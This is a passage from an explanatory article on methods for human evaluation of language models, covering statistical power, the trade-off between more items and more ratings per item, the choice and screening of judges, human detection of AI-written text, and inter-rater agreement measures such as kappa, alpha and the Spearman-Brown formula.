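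To find out how common low statistical power was, Card and colleagues examined papers from EMNLP 2019, a large conference on language processing. They found 117 comparisons on rating scales in 41 papers. Researchers used 100 items or fewer in 69% of these comparisons, and most often used three judges. Another survey, which Gehrmann and colleagues cite, found a median of 100 texts per human evaluation. Card and colleagues came across only one paper whose researchers used a power analysis to choose their sample size.

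Few papers reported how much their judges varied, so Card and colleagues estimated this from several larger datasets, some with as many as 20 ratings per item. They then simulated 200 experiments for each combination of judges, items and true difference. In a high-variance setting, typical of most of their datasets, three judges and 100 items gave adequate power only if the models differed by at least 0.2 of the length of the scale, or 0.8 of a point on a five-point scale. With their estimates, the formula above gives almost the same threshold, 0.19 of the scale. Even in a low-variance setting, three judges and 100 items gave too little power to detect a difference of 0.05 of the scale, which equals the team's 0.2 of a point. Detecting that difference with 100 items took ten or more judges per item.

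These results describe practice in 2019, and the estimates come from older systems for translation, summarisation and text generation. Judges may differ more or less over the long, fluent answers of current models. A team can start with these estimates, as Card and colleagues recommend, but should replace them with values from its own kind of task when it can.

Conventional power calculations are often unsuitable when a study samples both judges and texts. Psychologists face the same difficulty when a sample of participants responds to a sample of pictures or words, and Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014) argue in *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments...* that conventional methods fail to give appropriate answers there. A power analysis also applies only to the effect it was designed for. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026)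 reports that 200 dialogues with five raters each would give 80% power to detect agreement only slightly better than chance. That sample suited a study of agreement but might not be large enough to detect a small gap between two recommender systems.

### Simulations of ratings per item

In three linked papers, researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology and Google have studied the choice between more items and more ratings per item. In their basic set-up, unlike the team's, people label items, for example by marking a comment as toxic or not, and the researchers compare two simulated models by how closely the models' labels match people's. They draw model A's labels from the same distribution as the human labels, and add random errors to create model B. Since A is better by construction, a sound design should detect the difference. Homan and colleagues explain that the method can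 be adapted to people's ratings of generated text by dropping the human labels and simulating the ratings that each model's outputs receive.

In the earliest of the three papers, Homan and colleagues fitted their simulator to seven datasets. One of their measures was mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's mean response to an item and the mean human response. Even with 1,000 items, they needed at least 25 ratings per item to detect a difference on this measure. They concluded that five to ten ratings per item are too few for many common measures.

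Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, extended the simulator to labels with no order, such as categories of tweet. For each of five datasets, they found at least one measure on which 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough, usually with more than ten ratings per item. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, present this as good news for teams with modest budgets, but warn that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few.

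Both simulations treated the ratings of different items as independent, as if a different person had given each one. Real judges usually rate many items and carry their habits from one to the next. In the team's example, if 300 different people had each compared one pair of answers, with three people per prompt, the judge term would have been s_J²/300 instead of s_J²/3, and the standard error 0.100 instead of 0.175. An analyst who assumes independence treats the team's three judges as if they were 300 people, and so understates the standard error.

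### Following each judge across items

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (May 2026) removed this assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They resampled real ratings instead of drawing them from a fitted distribution, which required datasets that record who gave each rating.

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, asked 123 people in the United States to judge the safety of the same 350 conversations, in which a person tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They excluded 19 of these people for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings per conversation. They collected so many partly to let other researchers see what a panel of the usual three to five would have found. In the Stanford toxicity dataset, 17,280 people rated 107,620 social media comments in batches of 20, and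 the same people rated every comment in a batch. In D3code, 4,309 people from 21 countries judged whether 4,554 items were offensive, but each person rated only some of them.

Pandita and colleagues built simulated studies from these ratings in three ways:

- **Following every judge.** They drew a set of conversations and a set of judges, then used each chosen judge's rating of every chosen conversation. A strict judge therefore stayed in the study throughout. Only DICES allows this, because everyone rated everything.
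- **Ignoring who the judges are.** They drew a set of items, then made a separate draw for each item from the people who had rated it. This resembles the earlier simulations, since a judge's habits do not carry over from one item to the next. They applied it to all three datasets.
- **Following judges within a batch.** They drew batches of toxicity comments, then comments within each batch, then one set of judges for the whole batch.

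They drew model A's responses in the same way as the human ones, and altered a fixed share of model B's responses at random. They repeated each simulation 1,000 times and compared the results with runs in which they mixed the two models' responses. They tested budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 100 ratings per item, on eight measures.

The table shows the smallest budget that gave a p-value below 0.05 when the researchers altered 30% of B's responses, and the number of ratings per item that gave the lowest p-value. Accuracy is the share of items on which a model's most common label matches people's most common label. Precision is roughly how often a label is right when the model gives it.

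| Data and measure | Ignoring who the judges are | Following judges |
|---|---|---|
| DICES, accuracy | 5,000 ratings, 40 per item, p = 0.019 | 5,000 ratings, 40 per item, p = 0.045 |
| DICES, mean absolute error | 1,000 ratings, 40 per item, p = 0.020 | 1,000 ratings, 100 per item, p = 0.032 |
| DICES, precision | 50,000 ratings, 1 per item, p = 0.036 | Not significant at any budget |
| Toxicity, accuracy | 500 ratings, 1 per item, p = 0.035 | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item, p = 0.009 |
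| Toxicity, mean absolute error | 500 ratings, 9 per item, p = 0.011 | 1,000 ratings, 20 per item, p = 0.034 |

On DICES, the same 5,000 ratings gave a p-value for accuracy of 0.019 when the researchers ignored which judge gave each rating and 0.045 when they tracked this. Both are below 0.05, but tracking judges changed the result when the difference between the models was smaller. When the researchers altered 20% of model B's responses, accuracy became significant at 25,000 ratings if they ignored the judges' identities, but was still not significant at 50,000 if they tracked them. On the toxicity data, tracking judges raised the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 1,000 to 5,000. D3code doesn't allow this comparison because the researchers could resample it only without tracking judges.

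The direction of these results is convincing because it follows from the judge term in the formula. The exact budgets are less certain. Pandita and colleagues tested budgets in large steps, from 500 to 1,000 to 2,500, so a fivefold increase in the table could really be somewhat smaller or larger. They also had to simulate large panels from small real ones. The toxicity data have only five ratings per comment, so a simulated panel of 20 includes the same few people several times. When the researchers cut DICES to five raters, its p-values followed much the same pattern as those for toxicity, which suggests that some of the contrast between the datasets comes from the number of raters.

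The simulations may also make small sets of items look safer than they are. The budget of 1,000 ratings for mean absolute error on DICES, with judges followed, was 100 ratings for each of ten conversations. Ten conversations were enough partly because B's errors fell at random, so any ten contained a similar share of them. A real model may fail mainly on medical questions or long conversations, and ten items could easily miss those failures.

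### When one rating per item is enough

On the toxicity data, one rating per comment gave the best results for accuracy, precision and two related measures, whether or not Pandita and colleagues tracked individual judges. The 2025 simulations had also often favoured a single rating for accuracy. A majority vote can hide a difference between models. Suppose 70% of people would call a comment harmless, as would 70% of model A's responses and 60% of model B's. If researchers take one response each from the people, A and B, A matches the human label 58% of the time and B 54%. If they take a hundred from each and use the majority, all three labels are "harmless" almost every time, and the models look equal. The researchers would do better to collect ratings on new comments than to add more on the same ones.

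To learn how opinion divides, however, researchers need many judges per text, for example to tell a comment that 30% of people find offensive from one that 40% do. If a reply offends one user in five, a panel of three has about an even chance of including nobody who minds (0.8³ = 0.51). Measures that compare the whole spread of responses therefore tended to do best with dozens of ratings per item.

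Other measures fall in between. The measure called "wins" counts the items on which A comes closer than B to the human responses. Homan and colleagues found that it benefits more from extra items than from extra ratings per item. If A's error on an item is 0.10 and B's is 0.12, more ratings might change A's error to 0.11, but A still wins. Yet in the later simulations on DICES, wins did best with 100 ratings per item. The results for accuracy also changed between simulations. On DICES, accuracy needed 1,000 ratings at one per item in the 2025 simulation, but 5,000 at 40 per item in 2026, even when the researchers ignored who the judges were. Tracking judges therefore cannot explain the increase, which probably came from the switch from fitted distributions to real ratings. A team cannot safely copy the best split between items and ratings per item from a paper that used a different measure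 or different data.

Good evidence supports collecting one rating per item when a study compares average ratings. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) had professional translators mark errors in machine translations of 181 documents, from English into German and Chinese. Three translators, from a pool of seven for German and six for Chinese, assessed every system's version of each document. The researchers then simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings, and checked how often significant differences between systems in one study pointed the same way in another. With the total number of ratings fixed, studies with one rating per document were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings on half as many documents.

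The variance formula leads to the same advice for the team. Its three judges all rated the same 100 prompts. If each had rated a different 100, the team would have covered 300 prompts with the same amount of work, and the standard error would have fallen from 0.175 to 0.162. If twelve judges had each rated 25 different prompts, it would have fallen to 0.103. A study with one judge per item can still use many judges in total, which reduces the judge term. But if no two judges rate the same prompt, the team can't check whether they agree. To check this, it could have every judge rate a small share of the prompts.

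Riley and colleagues also found that studies were much more stable when the same translator rated every system's version of a document, about twice as stable for German as when the assignment was unrestricted. Their advice on single ratings is based on at most three ratings per document, all from experts who knew the task well, and they note that it may not carry over to untrained judges or other kinds of text. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Dorner and Hardt that points in a similar direction. Under its assumptions, labelling more items can be better than relabelling the same ones in some two-way comparisons if the budget is large enough.

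*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) proposes assigning more judges to items likely to divide opinion and fewer to clear cases. But its predictions of disagreement correlated only moderately with the real ratings, and its models often underestimated how far people would take opposing views. A team that relied on such predictions could assign too few judges to some of the most divisive items.

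### The case for small panels

The main defence of small panels is that judging takes time. *Qistas* (2026), a plan for testing the fairness of up to twelve language models, assigns two raters to each of 7,200 responses. At 25 judgments an hour, this would take 576 hours, or about 360 with the planned time-saving measures. At the same speed, the team's original 600 ratings would take 24 hours, and the design with 25 judges and 260 prompts, which reached 80% power, would take 520. In the Remote Labor Index, a judge needs an average of 11.4 minutes per project, so three judges spend about 137 hours in total on a single agent's 240 projects.

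A study with enough money may still lack suitable judges. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, aimed for at least three raters per item but reached that number for only 60% of items, which ruled out some of the planned statistical tests. The paper recommends releasing items in small batches and starting each batch only when the previous one has enough ratings, so that a shortage of raters reduces the number of items rated instead of leaving many with too few ratings.

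Small panels are easier to defend when the difference is large. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), four raters compared consultations by an AI system and by human audiologists on simulated cases, without knowing which was which. They scored the AI higher in 25 of 28, 25 of 30, 26 of 26 and 31 of 31 cases respectively. These shares average 93%, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points across raters. This is far above 50%, even with the stricter threshold that a panel of four requires. Adding similar raters would probably not reverse the result, although more varied cases might still reveal weaknesses. The original design of three judges and 100 prompts would also have about 80% power to detect a difference of half a point, if s_J really were 0.25.

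A small panel can also detect small differences if its judges hardly differ in their preferences between the models. Training and precise questions may make their preferences more alike. If s_J were 0.05 instead of 0.25, three judges and 100 prompts would give a standard error of 0.103, and the team would gain most from adding prompts. With 300 prompts rated by all three judges, the standard error would fall to 0.064, giving about 88% power to detect a difference of 0.2. But the team would need evidence from more than three people that s_J was so low. It could ask a dozen judges to rate the same 50 prompts in a pilot, and keep the panel of three only if the dozen judges' preferences between the models were close.

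## Who the judges are and how they work

Judges can agree closely because they all make the same mistake. The variance formula covers only random error, which shrinks as a team adds judges, and leaves out any bias that the whole pool of judges shares. If everyone in the pool tends to overrate A relative to B by b, the measured difference will centre on the true difference plus b, however many of them the team recruits.

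Suppose B's answers are better by 0.1, but the judges rate A 0.3 higher than they otherwise would because they like its confident layout. A would then lead by 0.2 on average. The team would find a significant lead for A, the worse model, about 21% of the time with three judges and 100 prompts, and about 80% of the time with 25 judges and 260 prompts, the design that reached 80% power.

Careless judges make real differences look smaller. If a fifth of the panel clicks at random, a difference of 0.2 shrinks to 0.16 on average, and adding judges won't restore it if the same share of them click at random. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, also distinguish random from systematic inconsistency, and name unsuitable judges as one source of the systematic kind.

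### The usual pools

Crowd workers take short paid tasks through platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. They work quickly and cheaply but have little reason to look beyond what they can judge at a glance. Gehrmann and colleagues cite work in which crowd workers struggled to assess usefulness and repetition in summaries but coped with other criteria. A few prolific workers often do most of the tasks, so the judgments can come from fewer people than it appears.

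Students are easy for academics to recruit, but they resemble each other in age and education, and some may guess which system their own department built. Authors who judge their own system know what it is supposed to do and want it to win. Yet from 2006 until 2016, the annual WMT evaluation of machine translation took its ratings from researchers who had entered it, according to *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021).

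Domain experts can spot errors such as a wrong dose, but they are scarce and may apply professional standards that users don't share. The work may also not use a judge's professional skills. One journalist in the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* checks AI-generated videos for visual faults and feels that the job uses no journalism skills.

Users know what they need, but they may prefer something that works badly for them. Elangovan and colleagues describe an experiment in which people preferred a two-level menu to a one-level menu, even though they worked faster and made fewer errors with the one-level menu.

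### Telling machine text from human text

Researchers once commonly tested a model by asking whether readers could tell its text from a person's. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) tested how well crowd workers could do this. They collected 50 stories, 50 local news articles and 50 recipes written by people, and generated as many of each with GPT-2 and GPT-3. Each of 780 workers read five texts of one kind and rated them on a four-point scale from definitely human to definitely machine. Workers identified the source correctly 57.9% of the time when the machine texts came from GPT-2, but 49.9% of the time when they came from GPT-3, which is no better than guessing.

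This result alone doesn't discredit the workers, since nobody can separate two sets of texts that are alike. Their explanations are more worrying. In a sample of 150, comments on form, such as spelling and tone, were nearly twice as common as comments on content. Some workers took spelling mistakes as a sign of a human author and others as a sign of a machine. Workers still chose one of the two "definitely" options about half the time.

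Clark and colleagues then gave 1,170 new workers one of three short trainings before they judged GPT-3's texts. Accuracy was 52% after written advice, 53% after practice with pairs of human and machine texts, and 55% after practice with three single texts that came with answers and explanations. Only the third training improved accuracy significantly, and only when all three kinds of text were combined. It also changed what workers looked at, as the share of comments about content rose from 25% to 50%.

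Most people still do little better than chance at telling newer models' text from human writing, and knowing the subject doesn't help much. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study in which eight spine surgeons couldn't identify AI-written personal statements from applicants in their field. In another study, 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic excerpts and 64% of human ones.

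Experience with AI writing seems to matter more. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired freelancers to judge whether non-fiction articles were written by a person or by AI. Half were by people and half by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro. Four freelancers who rarely or never used language models for writing labelled 57% of the AI articles in the first batch as AI-written, but also about 52% of the human ones. They rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. Five who often used such models for writing did far better, and their majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles.

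The majority verdict hid a sharp drop in one expert's detection rate. This person identified at least 87% of the AI articles in each of the first three batches, but only 17% of those by o1-pro, and none after the researchers had the model disguise its style. Skill in recognising one generation of models may therefore not carry over to the next, and the models tested are now about two years old. Experienced users may also be biased when rating quality if they mark down an answer for sounding like a chatbot.

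### Crowd workers and teachers rating stories

Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, tested judgments of quality more directly. They took 200 short story openings by Reddit users and 200 by GPT-2 from the same prompts. Three crowd workers and three English teachers rated each story from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, likability and relevance to the prompt. The researchers ran the crowd evaluation of the human-written stories on three different days, with new workers each time.

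| Judges and arrangement | Coherence, human stories | Coherence, GPT-2 | Relevance, human stories | Relevance, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, each kind rated separately | 3.92 to 4.11 | 3.82 | 3.46 to 3.71 | 3.44 |
| Crowd workers, both kinds side by side | 3.83 | 3.39 | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| Teachers, each kind rated separately | 4.38 | 3.73 | 3.82 | 2.54 |

GPT-2's stories often strayed from the prompt. The teachers penalised this heavily, but crowd workers who saw only GPT-2's stories rated them about as relevant as the human stories from the third day. Workers who saw both kinds together noticed the difference, so part of the problem was how the stories were presented, not the workers' ability.

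The teachers' advantage may be somewhat inflated, because they rated all 200 human stories first and GPT-2's a week later. They could remember the better stories when they marked the worse ones, whereas each crowd experiment used new workers. Three teachers hired through the freelance site Upwork also favoured the human stories, but they too rated those first. Hiring teachers added little to the cost of rating 200 stories, which was $144 with crowd workers, $187.50 with the first group of teachers and $262.50 with the Upwork group.

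This design depended on GPT-2 being a poor writer. Karpinska and colleagues could treat a higher score for human stories as a sign of good judging because the human stories were plainly better. Current models have weakened that assumption. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites an experiment in which readers identified the source of poems with 46.6% accuracy and rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty. Those readers may have had shallow taste, or the AI poems may have been more pleasant to read. Researchers can't tell which by assuming that the human poems were better.

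### Crowd workers and professional translators

Freitag and colleagues tested whether the choice of judges changed the ranking of translation systems. They took ten sets of English-to-German translations and ten of Chinese-to-English from the 2020 WMT competition, including some human translations. Six professional translators per language pair marked the errors they found, up to five per segment. Three translators reviewed each segment. Major errors usually carried a penalty of five points and minor errors one. The researchers also had crowd workers and a separate group of professionals rate the same translations from 0 to 6.

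The table gives the rank of three of these translations under each method.

| Translation | Original WMT ratings | Crowd workers, 0 to 6 | Professionals, 0 to 6 | Professionals marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human paraphrase, English to German | 10th | 5th | 3rd | 3rd |
| Second human version, Chinese to English | 9th | 7th | 2nd | 2nd |
| THUNLP's system, Chinese to English | 8th | 1st | 7th | 7th |

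The comparison with WMT mixes several causes. For Chinese to English, the WMT judges were crowd workers who compared each output with a human translation instead of the Chinese source. For English to German, they were researchers and translators, so crowd workers can't explain the paraphrase's last place there. Comparing the two groups who used the 0 to 6 scale is a cleaner test. Crowd workers gave all ten English-to-German translations average scores between 4.85 and 5.31, while the professionals' averages ranged from 3.32 to 5.16. The crowd gave one rating per segment and the professionals gave three, which would make the crowd's averages noisier but would not bring them closer together.

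Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowd workers prefer literal translations because these are easy to rate. The linguists who wrote the paraphrase changed the wording and sentence structure as much as they could, and only someone with a good command of both languages could see that it was still correct.

*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) warns that the studies in favour of crowd workers tested older, weaker systems and may not apply to better ones. The same caution now applies to the 2020 results. Professional judges matter more than they did if the remaining errors have become subtler, but if two systems now make almost no errors, the choice of judges may matter mainly for style.

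### Pay, fatigue and presentation

A worker paid per item earns more per hour by reading less. Karpinska and colleagues paid $0.20 to rate a single story, which comes to about $10 an hour at the teachers' average pace of 70 seconds. One crowd worker took a median of 13 seconds, which would bring in about $55 an hour. Amazon's records put this worker's average at 360 seconds, because people accept several tasks at once and Amazon times each task from when it is accepted. The researchers found the real times by measuring the gaps between submissions. Workers with a median below 40 seconds supplied about 42% of the ratings on average.

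Low pay was common when researchers began to rely on these platforms. *Investigating Memorization of Conspiracy Theories in Text Generation* (2021) cites average earnings of $2 to $5 an hour on Mechanical Turk. A higher fee per item is fairer, but judges still have an incentive to rush unless the team also checks how they work. Russell and colleagues paid $2 per article and required judges to explain each verdict in a paragraph, partly to make sure they had read the text.

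Even conscientious judges get tired. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) asked people to judge whether news fragments were written by a person or a machine. Accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 fragments and declined after about 30. But the exact turning point is doubtful. The paper reports 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people, just over two each, but also a minimum of five per person and a median of 12. These figures can't all be right, and few people can have judged many more than 30 fragments. About 98% of the fragments were machine-written, so the study is also a weak test of whether people can recognise human text.

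Judges' scores can change even without fatigue. Elangovan and colleagues cite research on recommendation systems in which 65% of users changed a rating when asked again after a short interval. People repeat extreme ratings more consistently than moderate ones, so this problem is worst when comparing two models of similar, moderate quality. The first item judges see can also anchor their view of later ones. Shuffling the order spreads this effect across both models but doesn't make any single judgment more accurate.

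Shuffling does not stop judges from mistaking fluent writing for true writing. Psychologists have found that people are more likely to believe a statement that is easy to process. Elangovan and colleagues connect this to the halo effect, in which an overall impression colours judgments of separate qualities. Nine of the 19 papers they sampled from leading medical journals ran this risk by using rating scales to assess whether a model's answers were correct and complete.

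Elangovan and colleagues recommend splitting an answer into separate facts and having judges check each one. Much of their evidence comes from psychology and user experience research rather than new experiments on language models, but Hosking and colleagues also found that their workers overlooked errors in confident text. However, checking facts separately doesn't show whether the answer as a whole is coherent.

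### Judges who use AI

Paid judges can now ask a chatbot to do the judging. In September 2026, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an article for the news site 404 Media, that OpenAI had hundreds of contractors reading and rating real ChatGPT conversations. A week later, Cox (2026) described contractors fired from OpenAI projects for using AI in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. One admitted using it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter that cited the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which hired two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said that its contracts prohibit language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

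Cox's interviews and documents are good evidence that this happens, but they don't show how often. One contractor said that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. Even an exact count of dismissals would leave out people who weren't caught and might include some who had done nothing wrong.

Reviewers look for repetitive words, certain punctuation habits and work finished suspiciously fast. According to an internal document, they should judge the overall pattern and must not use detection software such as GPTZero, because it is unreliable. In Russell and colleagues' tests, GPTZero detected every ordinary GPT-4o article but only 47% of the disguised articles by o1-pro. Human reviewers can be unreliable too. When colleagues post a suspicious example and ask whether it is AI, the answer is usually yes, according to one contractor, but possibly nobody in the discussion knows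 the truth. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) found that people who received no feedback made the most errors when they felt most confident.

Reviewers also can't look for signs of AI in vocabulary or punctuation when a judge pastes two answers into a chatbot and copies its verdict, because the judge submits only an "A" or a "B". If ten judges consult the same chatbot, the team pays for ten opinions and gets something closer to one. Their agreement will look excellent, and the whole panel will share any bias the chatbot has. Some judges spoil the data without using AI. Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst.

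### Qualification tests, attention checks and training

Researchers usually try to screen out poor judges before or during the work. In a typical set-up, *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022), a paper on text generation, used only workers with Mechanical Turk's "Master" status, put an attention check in every task and discarded the responses of anyone who failed.

Filters on a worker's record are the easiest to apply. Clark and colleagues required an approval rate above 95%, more than 1,000 completed tasks and a location in the United States. They still rejected 18.6% of participants, for instance because their explanations were copied or made no sense. Approval rates are a weak filter because clients seldom reject work. Karpinska and colleagues cite an estimate that 95% of workers have an approval rate of 98% or more. When they required 99% and 10,000 approved tasks, the share of ratings from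 workers who were too fast hardly changed. A location filter fails when workers use a VPN to hide their real country.

A qualification test, which Elangovan and colleagues call an "exam set", consists of questions with known answers. It can show that a candidate knows the maximum dose of a drug, but not that they will look up the dose in the eightieth answer they judge, or that they took the test themselves. Questions with agreed answers also tend to be clear-cut, while the real items may not be.

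Attention checks test whether judges are making an effort. Milička and colleagues added a multiple-choice question about the subject of the preceding texts. After two passages about the Gobi, the four options included "desert". Anyone who skimmed would pass, and so would a chatbot. Harder checks can expose more problems. *COMPASS* (2022) describes a study by Ippolito and colleagues in which workers did little better than chance on a hidden test question about filling gaps in stories. But even judges who read with some care may lack the skill or patience to find errors. Hosking's workers nearly always noticed mismatched texts but missed many false statements.

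Discarding ratings can change the scores a lot. On one of Karpinska's three days, removing the fast workers raised the average coherence of human stories from 3.92 to 4.33, twice the team's gap between A and B. A team that wants a minimum reading time should set it in advance, like any other exclusion rule.

Training addresses judges' ability more directly. Clark's workers had at most six practice texts. The teachers in Karpinska's study, who marked essays for a living, said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard. Milička and colleagues gave 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of texts, each with one text by a human and one by GPT-4o, and told half of the participants after each pair whether they were right. The participants who got this feedback became more accurate and better at knowing when they were unsure. The contrast with Clark's result suggests that a few examples are too little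 practice, though the languages, models and tasks also differed.

Feedback requires a correct answer, which exists for who wrote a text but not for whether a story is enjoyable. If researchers use their own verdicts to train judges on a question without a correct answer, the judges may learn to reproduce the researchers' taste. The judges' preferences will then differ less, which lowers s_J in the formula, while b may grow.

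### When experts are the wrong judges

Karpinska and colleagues recommend expert judges whenever possible, because teachers have practice in assessing writing. But a company that makes a story app for teenagers needs to know what teenagers enjoy. Two of the teachers met to discuss their disagreements. One had lowered a story's score for ungrammatical slang, which a reader might not have seen as a fault, while the other had raised it because the slang suited the prompt.

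Screening judges can exclude the people a product serves. Workers from countries where English is not the main language rated the coherence of human-written stories at 3.45, well below the other workers' scores. Karpinska and colleagues treat this as a reason to exclude them, which is probably right for a test of English prose. But for an assistant with customers around the world, the low score could mean that many of them will find the text hard to follow. Elangovan and colleagues point out that even a large panel can misrepresent the public if its recruitment favours one group.

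This objection is strong for clarity, tone and enjoyment, where the user's reaction is part of what the team wants to measure, but much weaker for correctness. A patient's satisfaction with a wrong dose doesn't make the dose safe, and a reader who knows no Chinese can't tell that a fluent English translation has reversed the meaning of the original.

The team with the printer assistant could therefore ask technicians whether each instruction is right for the machine, and ask customers to follow the instructions at home. It should report the two results separately. If technicians approve 90% of A's answers but only half the customers get their printers working, an average of 70% would hide that correct instructions were too hard to follow.

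## What agreement between judges shows

Researchers often defend a panel of judges by reporting how well its members agreed. High agreement is evidence of reliability, because judges who agree are probably interchangeable. But agreement also depends on the mix of items, and it cannot show whether the judges judged the right thing.

### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. It overstates reliability when one verdict is much more common than the other, because two people who accept nearly everything will mostly agree even if neither reads the answers. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, describes the coefficients that correct for this. The best known, Cohen's kappa, applies to two judges who sort the same items into categories:

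κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe).

Po is the observed agreement. Pe is the agreement expected by chance if each judge gave the same number of each verdict but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

Suppose two judges decide whether each of 100 answers is acceptable. Both accept 90, both reject 2, and each rejects 4 that the other accepts. They agree on 92 answers, so Po is 0.92. Each judge accepts 94 answers, so by chance they would both accept 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8836 of the answers and both reject 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.0036, which makes Pe 0.887. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29.

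Kappa is low because chance alone would produce nearly 89% agreement, and the judges exceeded that by only three of the remaining 11 percentage points. If half the answers had been bad and the judges had again split on 8, but had both accepted 46 and both rejected 46, Pe would have been 0.5 and kappa 0.84.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Do / De,

where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement that chance would produce. It works with any number of judges, copes with missing ratings, and can treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. For the first set of 100 answers, alpha is also 0.29.

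When most outputs are good, percent agreement can be high while kappa is low, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of how well language models extract the reasoning from court judgments, two sets of scores for the form of a summary matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point, yet kappa was −0.11. If one judge accepts every item and the other rejects a few, kappa is exactly zero, because Po and Pe both equal the share that the second judge accepts. This happened in parts of *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which tracks harms from AI through social media comments.

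Some statisticians attribute the low value to a fault in kappa. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) recounts Gwet's objection that kappa estimates chance agreement from all the ratings, as though the judges had made every one at random. Gwet's alternative coefficient, AC1, is 0.91 for the same 100 answers. Kraemer and colleagues defend kappa, arguing that it is hard for any measure to be reliable when the items are nearly all alike.

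Which figure is more useful depends on what the team wants to know. The low kappa hardly matters if the team only wants to estimate the share of acceptable answers, since both judges put it at 94%. But for finding the bad answers it matters a great deal, because the judges agreed on only 2 of the 10 answers that at least one of them rejected.

Fixed thresholds for "good" agreement do not account for this context. On Landis and Koch's widely used 1977 scale, a kappa between 0.21 and 0.40 is "fair" and one above 0.80 is "almost perfect". The two judges' agreement would be fair on the first set of answers and almost perfect on the second, although they disagreed on eight answers both times. A single kappa value also looks more precise than it is. For the first set, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.65. Kappa would have been 0.54 if the judges had agreed to reject just two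 of the eight disputed answers, one that only the first judge had rejected and one that only the second had.

### Single verdicts and averages

Kappa and alpha usually describe how well individual judges agree, but a team often reports the average of several, which is more reliable. Let V be the variance that comes from real differences between items, and E the variance that comes from one judge's errors. A single judge's reliability is r = V / (V + E). Averaging K judges divides E by K, which leads to the Spearman-Brown formula for the reliability of the average:

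R = K·r / (1 + (K − 1)·r).

If r is 0.25, a judge's errors contribute three times as much variance as the real differences do. With three judges, the two contributions are equal and R is 0.5. With twelve, the errors contribute a quarter as much as the real differences and R is 0.8. These figures depend on the assumption that the judges err independently, and V includes any error they all share.

Researchers often evaluate systems that recommend films or products in conversation by asking outsiders to read transcripts and rate them on the user's behalf. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* tests this practice on 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. The study recruited 124 crowd workers to rate the conversations from 1 to 5 on 18 criteria, and excluding seven of them left about five workers per conversation. A single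 worker's reliability ranged from 0.12 for humanness to 0.30 for accuracy and satisfaction, while the reliability of the workers' average rating ranged from 0.41 to 0.69. By the Spearman-Brown formula, raising the average's reliability to 0.8 would take ten workers per conversation for accuracy and thirty for humanness.

A simpler statistical model in the same study estimated a single worker's reliability at zero for 17 of the 18 criteria. The researchers attribute this to differences in strictness between workers. But Krippendorff's alpha also counts those differences as disagreement, and it ranged from 0.14 to 0.28. The zeros therefore look more like a problem in fitting the model than an accurate measure of the workers' reliability.

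The workers' scores for satisfaction, trust and willingness to use the system or buy through it rose and fell together, which suggests that the workers formed one overall impression instead of rating 18 separate things. Even a reliability of 0.69 doesn't show that they knew whether the person looking for a film was satisfied.

Pooling can also produce a stable ranking from unreliable individual choices. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write legal documents at three intended levels of quality, and asked practising lawyers to choose between them in pairs. A lawyer picked the document from the higher level 67% of the time, and agreed with most of the other lawyers 66% of the time. Yet when the researchers pooled the choices of about 17 lawyers on each task, the resulting order had an average rank correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, where 1 means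 the two are identical. Simple probability explains most of this. If 17 people choose independently and each has a 67% chance of choosing one side, the majority will choose it about 93% of the time.

### When low agreement counts against an evaluation

A reader who sees an alpha of 0.3 may conclude that the evaluation is bad. That conclusion rests on several assumptions.

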